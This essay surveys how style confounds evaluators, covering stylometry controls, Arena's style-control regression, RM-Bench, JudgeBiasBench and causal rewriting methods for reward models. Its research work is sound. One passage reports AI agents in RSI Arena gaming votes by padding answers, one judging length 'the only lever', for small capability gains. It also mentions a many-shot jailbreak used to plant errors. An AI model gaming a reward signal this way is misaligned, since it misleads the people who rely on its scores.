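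On the cleaner data, the content-only baseline's AUC fell from 0.961 to 0.950. Its overall score, an average of several measures, fell from 0.874 to 0.852, while the overall score for character n-grams barely changed (0.927 and 0.926). The ranking of methods also varied less between test splits. On the random samples, character n-grams sometimes came first and sometimes lost to a text-compression method.

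An AUC of 0.950 is still very high for a program that uses only content words. Personal word choice may account for some of it, but so may topic similarity within pairs, which this audit does not check. Wang reports that in the PAN data, two texts by the same author tend to be closer in topic than two texts by different authors. The baseline scores a pair by how similar its content words are, so this can raise its AUC even when both topics are new. An audit therefore has to compare the two texts in each test pair, as well as comparing the training set with the test set.

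### Why no feature is free of topic

Researchers have often asked which features are independent of topic. Wang argues that the answer depends on the encoding, the scoring rule, and the test split as well as the feature, so no feature is independent of topic in itself.

The swapping experiment supports the claim about scoring rules, since naive Bayes and the SVM used the same character trigrams but differed by more than 20 percentage points after the swap. The test split can matter just as much. Sapkota and colleagues (2015) sorted character trigrams into ten types. Trigrams with punctuation in the middle were the least accurate type on a single-domain news corpus (12.4%) and the most accurate on a cross-domain one (46.1%).

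The evidence about encoding is less direct. Eder (2022) kept the same list of words but divided each word's count by the combined count of that word and words of similar meaning, instead of by the length of the text. This raised F1, a standard accuracy score, from 0.908 to 0.959 on a collection of novels. As Wang reports it, the experiment used only that collection and did not test what happens when the topic changes.

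If Wang is right, a new method needs to score well at finding authors and also be tested for whether it relies on content. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham et al., 2026) computes one embedding for style and another for content. It trains the system on difficult pairs, such as texts by one author on different topics and texts by different authors on similar topics. On a set of Amazon reviews, the method scored 97 out of 100 for ranking the right author near the top, compared with 94 at an earlier stage of training without the separate embeddings.

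That improvement fits the idea that separating style from content helps, but a ranking score can't show that the separation worked. In a benchmark that Wang describes, the embedding best at finding authors scored 77.6 out of 100 on that task but only 0.106 on a test of independence from content. The embedding trained on Reddit conversations scored 45.9 on the first and 0.323 on the second, and no embedding did well on both.

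### Applying the controls to evaluators

The table below adapts these controls to reward models and judges, using an analogy that none of the stylometry studies above proposes. The analogy is imperfect because authorship is a matter of fact, while people can disagree about which answer is better. Form can also make an answer better, whereas a text's topic never determines who wrote it. The controls therefore work best on prompts where the difference in form serves no purpose.

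| Control | In stylometry | For an evaluator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed data | Every author writes on every topic | Write correct and incorrect answers to each question in every style | Some combinations are unnatural, such as a very short answer to a question that needs a long one |
| Swapped pairings | Authors exchange topics between training and testing | Train a reward model on pairs whose correct answer is longer, then test it on pairs whose correct answer is shorter | Requires control of the training data, so it can't test a finished reward model |
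| Sorted mistakes (topic confusion) | Count wrong guesses that follow the topic | Offer wrong answers in several styles and count which ones the evaluator picks | The wrong answers must be equally bad |
| Matched pairs | Compare different authors in one conversation | Compare correct and incorrect answers with the same length, formatting and source model | Unmeasured differences in style remain |
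| Masking | Hide content words | Remove formatting, or put every answer into one plain style, before scoring | May remove content or useful form |
| Nuisance-only baseline | Identify authors from content words alone | Predict the preferred answer from style alone | Style may be a real sign of quality |
| Leakage audit | Look for similar topics in the training and test sets, and within test pairs | Look for shared source models and writing habits in the same places | A similarity measure can miss the habit that matters |
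| Parallel texts | Compare versions with the same content in different styles | Rewrite an answer to change one attribute of its form | The rewrite may change the content too |

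## Adjusting human votes for length and formatting

A crossed design requires control over who writes what and in which style. Researchers lack that control with public votes on chatbots, so they adjust for style afterwards. The best-known adjustment is style control on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena calls each comparison a battle and ranks the models by the results.

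### How style control works

The ordinary ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model with one strength for each language model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024), the research group behind the site added terms for four differences between the answers: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The chance that Model A beats Model B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big), \qquad z_f = \text{standardise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right).$$

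Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the amounts of a feature in their answers, and $\gamma_f$ is the feature's coefficient. A regression on all the votes estimates the strengths and coefficients together, and the adjusted leaderboard ranks the models by strength alone.

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or about 0.33. Standardising then rescales the result so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles.

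LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length. If two models are equally strong and Model A's answer is one standard deviation longer, with the same formatting, Model A should win $\sigma(0.249) \approx 56\%$ of the time. At two standard deviations, it should win 62%. Suppose instead that Model A wins 60% of the battles in which its answer is one standard deviation longer. A win rate of 60% corresponds to 0.405 inside $\sigma$, and length accounts for 0.249 of that. The remaining 0.156 is the difference in strength, so Model A should win about 54% of battles in which the two answers match in style.

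The formatting coefficients were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. They depend on which other variables are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient then included part of the preference for length.

### What changed in the rankings

The table shows how some models moved on the overall leaderboard in 2024, according to LMSYS. Several models could share a rank.

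| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The two small models fell and the two Claude models rose. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to joint first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled for length and eight when it controlled for formatting, even though length had the larger coefficient. How far a model moves depends on both the coefficient and how much its answers differ from its rivals' answers.

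In April 2025, Arena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the adjustment. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted each chatbot's tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Adjusting for tone may therefore deny a model credit for following such instructions.

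Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. However, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the leaderboard for models with web search went back to the ordinary ranking in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that it had inserted into ongoing chats. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a regression term for each effect. The advantage for the same organisation could come from a familiar writing style or from better continuity with the earlier answers.

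### Newer estimates

Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked visitors to vote in blind battles. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and trained it further. The researchers used Arena's formula in both stages, so the coefficients are on the same kind of scale as those from 2024.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Stage 1 (95% interval) | Stage 2 (95% interval) |
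|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The intervals are wide because the estimates rest on 795 votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second. Length seems to matter more in the second stage and bold text seems to matter less, but the intervals overlap, so chance could explain both changes. The clearest difference from 2024 is the preference for lists, which was well above Arena's figure in both stages.

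A much larger set of votes comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 127,092 French-language battles between 116 models, with terms for formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. They measured variety of vocabulary as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, a measure that barely depends on the answer's length.

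| Feature | Change in the odds of winning, per standard deviation | 95% interval | Win rate between equally strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 14.9% to 18.9% | 53.9% |
| Bold | +11.0% | 8.8% to 13.6% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 5.7% to 10.6% | 52.0% |

These figures aren't comparable with Arena's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the plain difference between the answers, whereas Arena standardises the relative difference. The estimates again depend on which other terms the regression includes. Bold raised the odds by 20.4% in a regression with formatting alone, and by 11.0% once length and language were included.

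The Compar:IA votes also suggest that one coefficient per feature is too simple. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning when the answers were shorter than the median, but only 6.3% higher odds when they were longer. Code blocks helped in coding tasks (+13.1%) and hurt in writing tasks (−6.1%), though the task labels came from unvalidated keyword rules. The average effect over all tasks was close to zero, so a regression without task types would make voters seem indifferent to code blocks.

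### Models tuned to voters

A leaderboard gives developers a reason to train for votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on Arena. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 battles, added the public version of Maverick to the site, and changed its policies.

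The experimental model later fell when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis, which suggests that these had won it some votes. The public version shared last place among 13 models in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a leaderboard with its own voters and a similar style adjustment. Scale AI published that ranking five months later, when several of the other models were newer, so the result doesn't show how much the tuning had helped.

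Developers can also gain from a leaderboard without undisclosed tuning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes developers testing models privately on Arena and reporting only selected scores. It also argues that the companies with the most access to Arena's data could fit their models to its voters' preferences.

Huang and colleagues observed such fitting directly because they recorded what each agent did with its votes. Each agent received between 213 and 276 battles and no hint about what patterns they contained. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and it changed its system prompt and training answers to produce longer responses. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and checkpoints. By the agent's own measurement, that model agreed with the votes about as well as answer length alone did.

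The median answer from the chatbot trained by the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its style-adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's own chatbot, the reference in both stages, to 35 points below. Over the same period, it closed only four more percentage points of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's chatbot on a set of capability benchmarks. Not every gain came from length, since another chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed about as long as before.

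### Raters who prefer flawed answers

The adjustment changes the ranking but not the votes, and reward models learn from votes like these. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how much raters care about errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, with planted factual errors, language mistakes or a shorter length, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed the instructions. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Crowd workers compared all the answers in pairs, and twenty experts with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

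The results are Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. The table uses the published ratings to show how much each flaw lowers an answer's rating compared with a correct answer of about 100 words.

| Flaw | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 words instead of 100 | −121 | −133 |
| Several major factual errors | −66 | −270 |
| Frequent grammatical mistakes | −76 | −54 |

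Among the crowd workers, halving an answer's length lowered its rating nearly twice as much as adding several major errors. They rated the longer answers with major errors at 1025 and the short, correct answers at 970, which implies that the flawed answer would win about 58% of the time. The experts rated them at 892 and 1029, respectively, which implies that the short, correct answer would win about 69% of the time. Even when asked about accuracy separately, the crowd workers rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as high as short, correct ones (963).

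Some of the preference for longer answers is reasonable, since a 100-word answer can include more useful detail. But that doesn't explain why major errors lowered ratings so little when the answers were the same length. The crowd workers were also judging answers to questions they hadn't asked, whereas Arena's visitors write their own prompts and may have more reason to check the answers. The expert ratings are less certain because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 comparisons.

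Style control could correct for the penalty on short answers, but not for how little raters penalized errors. A length term makes no adjustment when two answers are equally long, even if one of them is wrong. If the raters missed the error, the regression treats their vote as evidence about the models' strengths.

### What the adjustment removes

Style control gives each model its own strength term, so the coefficient for bold can't be high merely because better models use more bold. In the Compar:IA votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold raised the odds of winning by 29.1% when they left out the models' strengths and by 11.0% when they included them.

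The safeguard doesn't cover differences among a single model's answers. A model may write more when it has more to say, or add a worked explanation that makes its answer both longer and better. LMSYS gave the example of explaining a reasoning problem, and described its own analysis as observational. Scale AI's regression included the time each answer took to load, and slower answers won more often. Voters may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, as Scale AI suggests, but the slower answers may also have been better in ways the regression didn't measure.

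If the regression leaves out a style feature, that feature's effect on votes remains in the models' estimated strengths. Until April 2025, a cheerful tone counted as strength on Arena's adjusted leaderboard, except where it varied with length or formatting. Arena's four original features also do not measure vocabulary, which had the largest of the three associations in the Compar:IA table above. A developer who trains a model on votes can raise its score through omitted features without knowing what they are.

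Adjusting for length can also remove too much. Suppose every answer consists only of useful facts, each 20 words long. Model A usually gives five facts and Model B three, although both vary from prompt to prompt. Voters care only about the facts, and each extra fact adds 0.5 to the argument of $\sigma$. When the models give five and three facts, Model A wins $\sigma(1) \approx 73\%$ of the time.

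We then fit a regression with a strength for each model and, for simplicity, the raw difference in word count. Two extra facts add 40 words, so the coefficient is 0.025 per word. Length then accounts for Model A's whole advantage, and the two models get equal strengths. The adjusted leaderboard would show a tie, even though Model A gives more useful answers.

Suppose instead that both models give the same facts, that Model A's extra words are padding, and that voters favor longer answers by 0.025 per word. The lengths and the chances of winning are the same as before, so the regression again gives equal strengths. This time the tie is correct, but the votes and word counts don't show which case holds.

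Defenders of the adjustment can reply that it answers the narrower question of which model voters would prefer if both answers had the same length and formatting. In both invented cases, they would prefer neither. Someone who plans to set a word limit may well want to know this, while someone who will use the models with their default length and formatting should look at the unadjusted ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and presenting the adjustment as a choice about what to measure.

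This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the regression correctly predicting matched comparisons, even for models that rarely write answers of similar length. The chatbot whose median answer is 61 tokens is a hard case. A single coefficient for length may understate the handicap of very short answers, as the Compar:IA results for short and long answers suggest. If so, part of that chatbot's 172-point gain could come from an effect of length that the adjustment missed. The longer answers may also have been more complete, and the extra training may have improved them in other ways.

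The choice of ranking matters because the full adjustment moved 36 of Compar:IA's 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether it brought the ranking closer to benchmarks that don't use votes, and found no sign that it did. For 38 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after adjusting for all the measured features. The uncertainty was too large for any of these differences to be clear. A benchmark of technical skill also doesn't measure whether a longer explanation was more useful to the person who asked for it.

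Researchers can tell padding from substance only by varying the style of an answer while keeping its content fixed, then collecting new votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending such an experiment two years later.

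## Test sets that cross correctness with style

Researchers who write the answers can choose how style and correctness combine, instead of adjusting for the combinations chatbots happen to produce. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,327 prompts. Each prompt has a correct answer and a wrong one, both written in three styles, and the test compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one. Crossed corpora in authorship studies use the same design.

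The wrong answer can differ from the correct one by a single word. In one pair, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

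### Where the wrong answers come from

Older test sets often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so an evaluator could do well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues took most of their answers, both right and wrong, from a single model, GPT-4o.

| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer with factual errors added by GPT-4o |
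| Maths | 529 | A GPT-4o attempt with the right result | A GPT-4o attempt with the wrong result |
| Code | 228 | A GPT-4o program that works | A GPT-4o program that fails |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 157 | GPT-4o's helpful answer | A refusal from GPT-4o under over-cautious instructions |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 284 | GPT-4o's refusal | A harmful answer from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 |

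The chat errors came from a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt full of examples of a model doing what it would normally refuse to do. Human annotators then confirmed that each original answer was accurate and its altered version was not. Maths answers were checked against known solutions, and code with automatic tests.

The safety pairs are less well controlled. A scorer that always preferred the refusal would be right on 284 of the 441 prompts, or 64%. On harmful prompts, the two answers also come from different models, so provenance varies with correctness.

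GPT-4o's ordinary answers, which are long and use Markdown (a simple code for headings, lists and bold type), served as the most elaborate of the three styles. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a long plain version, then summarise that to make a concise one.

### The nine comparisons

Suppose a reward model gives one point for correctness and adds nothing for the concise style, 0.6 for the longer style and 1.2 for the longer style with Markdown. The table shows the correct answer's lead in each comparison and the comparison's group.

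| Correct answer | Against wrong, concise | Against wrong, longer | Against wrong, longer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | +1.0 (normal) | +0.4 (hard) | −0.2 (hard) |
| Longer | +1.6 (easy) | +1.0 (normal) | +0.4 (hard) |
| Longer with Markdown | +2.2 (easy) | +1.6 (easy) | +1.0 (normal) |

The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in the normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the hard ones. The invented reward model scores 100% on the easy and normal comparisons but 67% on the hard ones, because it ranks a wrong answer with Markdown above a concise correct answer.

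A scorer that responds only to style would get 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. The normal comparisons would all be ties, so it would get 50% of them by guessing. Its average over the three groups would be 50%, the same as guessing on every comparison.

### Scores since 2024

In October 2024, the reward model with the best overall accuracy scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons. Thirteen of the top twenty scored below 50%, so they usually picked the wrong answer when its style was more elaborate. The table compares two models from 2024 with later results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

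| Evaluator | Published | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | October 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | October 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | July 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | July 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| CDRRM-14B | March 2026 | 90.9% | 88.6% | 83.4% |
| Reward model built on Gemma 2 9B | September 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

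SOLAR had the best hard score of the 2024 top twenty, but its easy score was lower than its hard score, so it seems to have scored plainer answers higher. A high hard score is therefore evidence against a style preference only if the easy score is about as high.

CDRRM-14B, which writes criteria for each prompt before comparing the answers, comes much closer to that. It scores 37 percentage points higher than the 2024 leader on the hard comparisons but only two points higher on the easy ones. Ordinary reward models have improved too. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8% for the Llama-based 8B model in the Skywork V2 series. Even if that model had perfect scores on the easy and normal comparisons, it would need at least 78% on the hard ones to reach that average.

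Newer evaluators don't always do better. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained the Gemma model in the table as a baseline on a 2024 dataset of roughly 80,000 preference pairs, and it did worse on the hard comparisons than the 2024 leader. The Skywork V2 models were trained on 26 million pairs, and the smallest scores higher than the 2024 leader on the hard comparisons with less than a tenth of the parameters. The training data probably explain much of the improvement, though the underlying language models also changed. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reported an overall score of 76.1% for a new 8B judge, below the 82.6% that Skywork's Qwen3-based 8B model had reached more than a year earlier.

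An overall hard score can also hide large differences between domains. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *BiasReducer*. On the hard comparisons, the models averaged 26.1% in chat, 32.4% in code, 40.9% in maths and 84.7% in safety. Telling a refusal from a harmful answer is much easier than noticing one wrong fact. The overall score is 52.5% if every prompt counts equally but 46.0% if every domain does, as in the official scoring, so whether these models appear to do better than guessing depends on the choice of average.

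The three styles also differ in content. In chat, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the longer plain wrong ones 406. The concise answers are summaries that must leave out most of the detail, so a user might reasonably prefer an answer ten times as long with one small mistake. Removing Markdown seems to have removed content too. Correct safety answers shrank from 385 tokens to 172, probably more than the formatting symbols alone could account for. The code answers are a cleaner test because their lengths are closer, averaging 503 tokens for the concise correct ones and 623 for the longer plain wrong ones.

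Liu and colleagues, who created RM-Bench, also tested whether its scores predict the results of reinforcement learning, using four reward models and the policies trained with them. RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the policies' performance on maths, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. With so few models, the correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### More features, and real votes

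RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers more features with JudgeBiasBench, a test set with seven subsets on what the researchers call superficial quality. For each subset, they took 500 pairs of answers with human labels from HelpSteer3-Preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash edited both answers, weakening a feature in the preferred one and adding it to the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the edited pairs, and the researchers kept the 2,380 out of 3,500 on which it still agreed with the human label.

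They measure the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. The table gives this share for a judge and two reward models.

| Feature added to the worse answer | Pairs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 291 | 11.2% | 15.5% | 38.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 304 | 22.1% | 20.4% | 35.2% |
| Assertive tone | 351 | 5.9% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
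| Agreement or flattery | 295 | 8.1% | 13.7% | 19.8% |
| Specific details | 362 | 1.7% | 7.9% | 18.9% |
| Emotional tone | 397 | 5.5% | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| Citations and authorities | 380 | 3.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% |

Before the edits, the two reward models ranked the pairs almost equally well (83.0% and 83.1%), so their ordinary accuracy did not reveal the difference. Some of the edits change content as well as form. An invented reference or figure is a false claim, so an evaluator that can detect it has another reason to reject the answer.

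The measure counts only verdicts that change from correct to incorrect. Over the seven subsets and two others about gender and race, the Skywork model lost 288 correct verdicts but gained 243, a net loss of 45 in 3,004 pairs. The other reward model lost 588 and gained 161. Many of the Skywork model's reversals may therefore be in pairs whose two answers it scored almost equally, where any edit could change the verdict in either direction. However, the filter could also have produced some of the gains, because it favoured edited pairs in which the better answer was still clearly better.

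Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu, Miao and colleagues built to test their method, uses unedited answers and real votes. They selected single-turn English battles with a clear winner and no code from a public set of Arena votes. They kept only those in which the voter preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown, then sampled 1,000 of them.

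The table shows their results for five reward models before any correction. The RM-Bench column counts every prompt equally, and the JudgeBiasBench column gives accuracy on the edited pairs.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBiasBench | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 73.9% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3% | 57.8% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 70.1% | 34.1% |
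| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 70.1% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Average | 52.5% | 67.0% | 32.8% |

On average, these reward models chose the longer answer in two-thirds of the battles where the voter had chosen the shorter one. A good result on constructed pairs may not carry over to ordinary chatbot answers. The Skywork model did best on both sets of rewritten answers but second worst on the real votes. InternLM2 was worst on JudgeBiasBench and best on the votes.

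Selecting battles by their outcome also selects for voters' mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 600 of 1,000 battles and voters identify the better answer 80% of the time. The shorter answer wins 320 battles on merit and 120 by mistake, so an evaluator that always identified the better answer would agree with only 73% of those 440 votes. But mistakes alone are unlikely to explain an average of 32.8%. In this example, a perfect evaluator would score that low only if voters identified the better answer less than half the time.

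### Checking a test set for leaks

Right and wrong answers can differ in style because of how researchers produced them, and an evaluator could use that difference without judging the content. To check for this, researchers can train a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones by style alone, the reverse of the content-only baseline in stylometry. They can also paraphrase every answer and see whether evaluators' accuracy changes.

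Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ran both checks on 2,830 pairs of answers that test whether an evaluator prefers answers suited to a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, with instructions to follow the user's criteria in one and avoid them in the other. These instructions could easily have made the answers differ in style too.

For the style check, Ma and colleagues trained two logistic regressions on 80% of the users and tested them on the rest. One used the frequencies of 150 function words. The other used five measures: token count, sentence count, average sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary variety.

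| Style-only classifier | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Style counts | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

For the paraphrase check, another language model reworded all the answers while keeping their meaning. Six reward models had scored between 59.5% and 68.0% on the original answers. On the paraphrases, the largest change was a drop of 2.1 percentage points.

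The style check supports a weaker conclusion than Ma and colleagues' claim that reward models don't rely on superficial cues in their benchmark. Classifiers using only style features reached accuracies of 61% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, so these features carry some information about which answer is the chosen one. Three of the six reward models scored no higher than the best style-only classifier, so their accuracy is compatible with using style alone. The features are unlikely to explain much higher scores, such as those of Gemini 3 Flash, the best evaluator tested, which reached 76% in one domain and about 98% when it had the user's criteria.

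A richer classifier might find more information in headings, tone or word choice than the regressions did. If the regressions labelled answers one at a time, their accuracy also understates what a comparison of two answers could achieve. With normally distributed style scores, 65% accuracy on single answers corresponds to $\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.65)\big) \approx 71\%$ on independent pairs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. But the regressions were fitted to the benchmark's own labels, which showed which stylistic features went with the chosen answers. A reward model isn't fitted to those labels, so it would benefit from these features only if its existing preferences happened to point the same way.

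The paraphrase check is better evidence about what the reward models use, and it suggests that they don't depend on exact wording. But a paraphrase can keep an answer's length, number of sentences and order of points. In Sun and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing also did little to hide which chatbot had written an answer. Retraining the style-only classifiers on the paraphrased answers would show how much of the style difference survived.

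The scores on the original answers are also a concern. The largest Skywork model scored 62.0% on them in this check but averages 68.5% in the paper's main results. This 6.5-point gap is three times as large as the biggest change from paraphrasing.

Besides style, an evaluator could use general helpfulness to guess which answer was chosen, without knowing anything about the user. In the society domain, human raters gave the chosen answers an average of 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30.

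### What accuracy cannot measure

Even a test set without leaks would not show how much an attribute adds to the score. If each step up in style added $s$ points instead of 0.6 in the invented reward model, the correct answer would lead by $1-s$, $1-s$ and $1-2s$ in the three hard comparisons. The hard score would be 100% for any $s$ below 0.5, 67% for any $s$ between 0.5 and 1, and 0% for any $s$ above 1. Reward models with $s = 0.55$ and $s = 0.95$ would therefore have identical accuracy tables, although the second rewards style much more.

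A reward model can also produce a perfect table while still rewarding style. With $s = 0.4$, it gets all nine comparisons right but scores an answer with Markdown 0.8 points higher than an equally correct concise one. In best-of-N selection among correct answers, it would choose the version with Markdown every time.

A hard score can also rise without the evaluator treating style differently. If correctness were worth three points instead of one, the original style bonuses of 0.6 and 1.2 would never change a verdict. Better error detection may therefore explain part of the improvement since 2024, especially as scores on the normal comparisons also rose.

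The scores contain more information than the verdicts. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the edits reduced the better answer's average lead from 9.15 to 8.54 points for the Llama-based Skywork model and from 1.44 to 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2. Since the two models use different scales, the relative reductions of 7% and 36% are easier to compare. But these averages combine nine kinds of edit, and most of the edits changed both answers. To measure how much one attribute affects the score, a tester has to change it in a single answer and compare that answer's score before and after.

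## Measuring one attribute's effect by rewriting responses

Suppose a reward model gives a long answer a score of 4.0. To measure the causal effect of length on that score, we need to know what the same answer would score if it were shorter but otherwise identical. We can't get this directly from a dataset that contains only the long version.

Let $W = 1$ for responses that have an attribute, such as being long, and $W = 0$ for responses that lack it. Each response then has two possible versions, $Y(1)$ with the attribute and $Y(0)$ without it, which match in every other respect. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average difference between their scores:

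$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\big].$$

In a medical trial the treatment might be a drug, and here it is the attribute. The same average over only the responses that already have the attribute is the effect on the treated (ATT). Over the responses that lack it, the average is the effect on the untreated (ATU):

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 1\big], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 0\big].$$

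The ATT, ATU and ATE can differ a lot. Suppose that removing headings from answers organised around them lowers their score by 1.0 point, while adding headings to plain answers raises it by only 0.2. The ATT is then 1.0 and the ATU is 0.2. If 30% of the answers have headings, the ATE is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Someone worried that a policy could raise its score by adding headings to everything needs the ATU, because the ATE would overstate the danger.

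### Why comparing groups fails

A simple way to estimate the effect of length on the score is to subtract the average score of the short responses from that of the long ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) call this the naive estimate in *RATE*. Confounding can distort it.

A reward model might give 2 points for a correct answer and nothing for length. If 80% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones are correct, their average rewards are 1.6 and 0.8. The naive estimate of the length effect is the difference between these averages, 0.8, even though the true effect is zero.

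Adding more evaluators would not remove the problem. Shin and Sala (2026) prove this in *VoirDire* for a simplified panel of judges whose scores depend on quality and one surface feature. With two judges, one might respond only to quality and the other only to length. If quality and length vary independently and equally widely, swapping the judges' roles leaves the overall pattern of scores unchanged, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which judge responds to length. Rewriting a response to change its length but not its quality identifies that judge, because only that judge's score will change.

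### Rewriting the response twice

If a language model could shorten an answer and change nothing else, the difference between a reward model's scores for the two versions would be the effect of length on that answer's score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a paper on training reward models with rewritten answers, calls perfect rewrites like this intractable to generate. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to shorten a film review, it also removed stray HTML tags. GPT-4o tends to produce tidy, slightly formal prose whatever the instruction, and that tidiness may affect the reward model's score.

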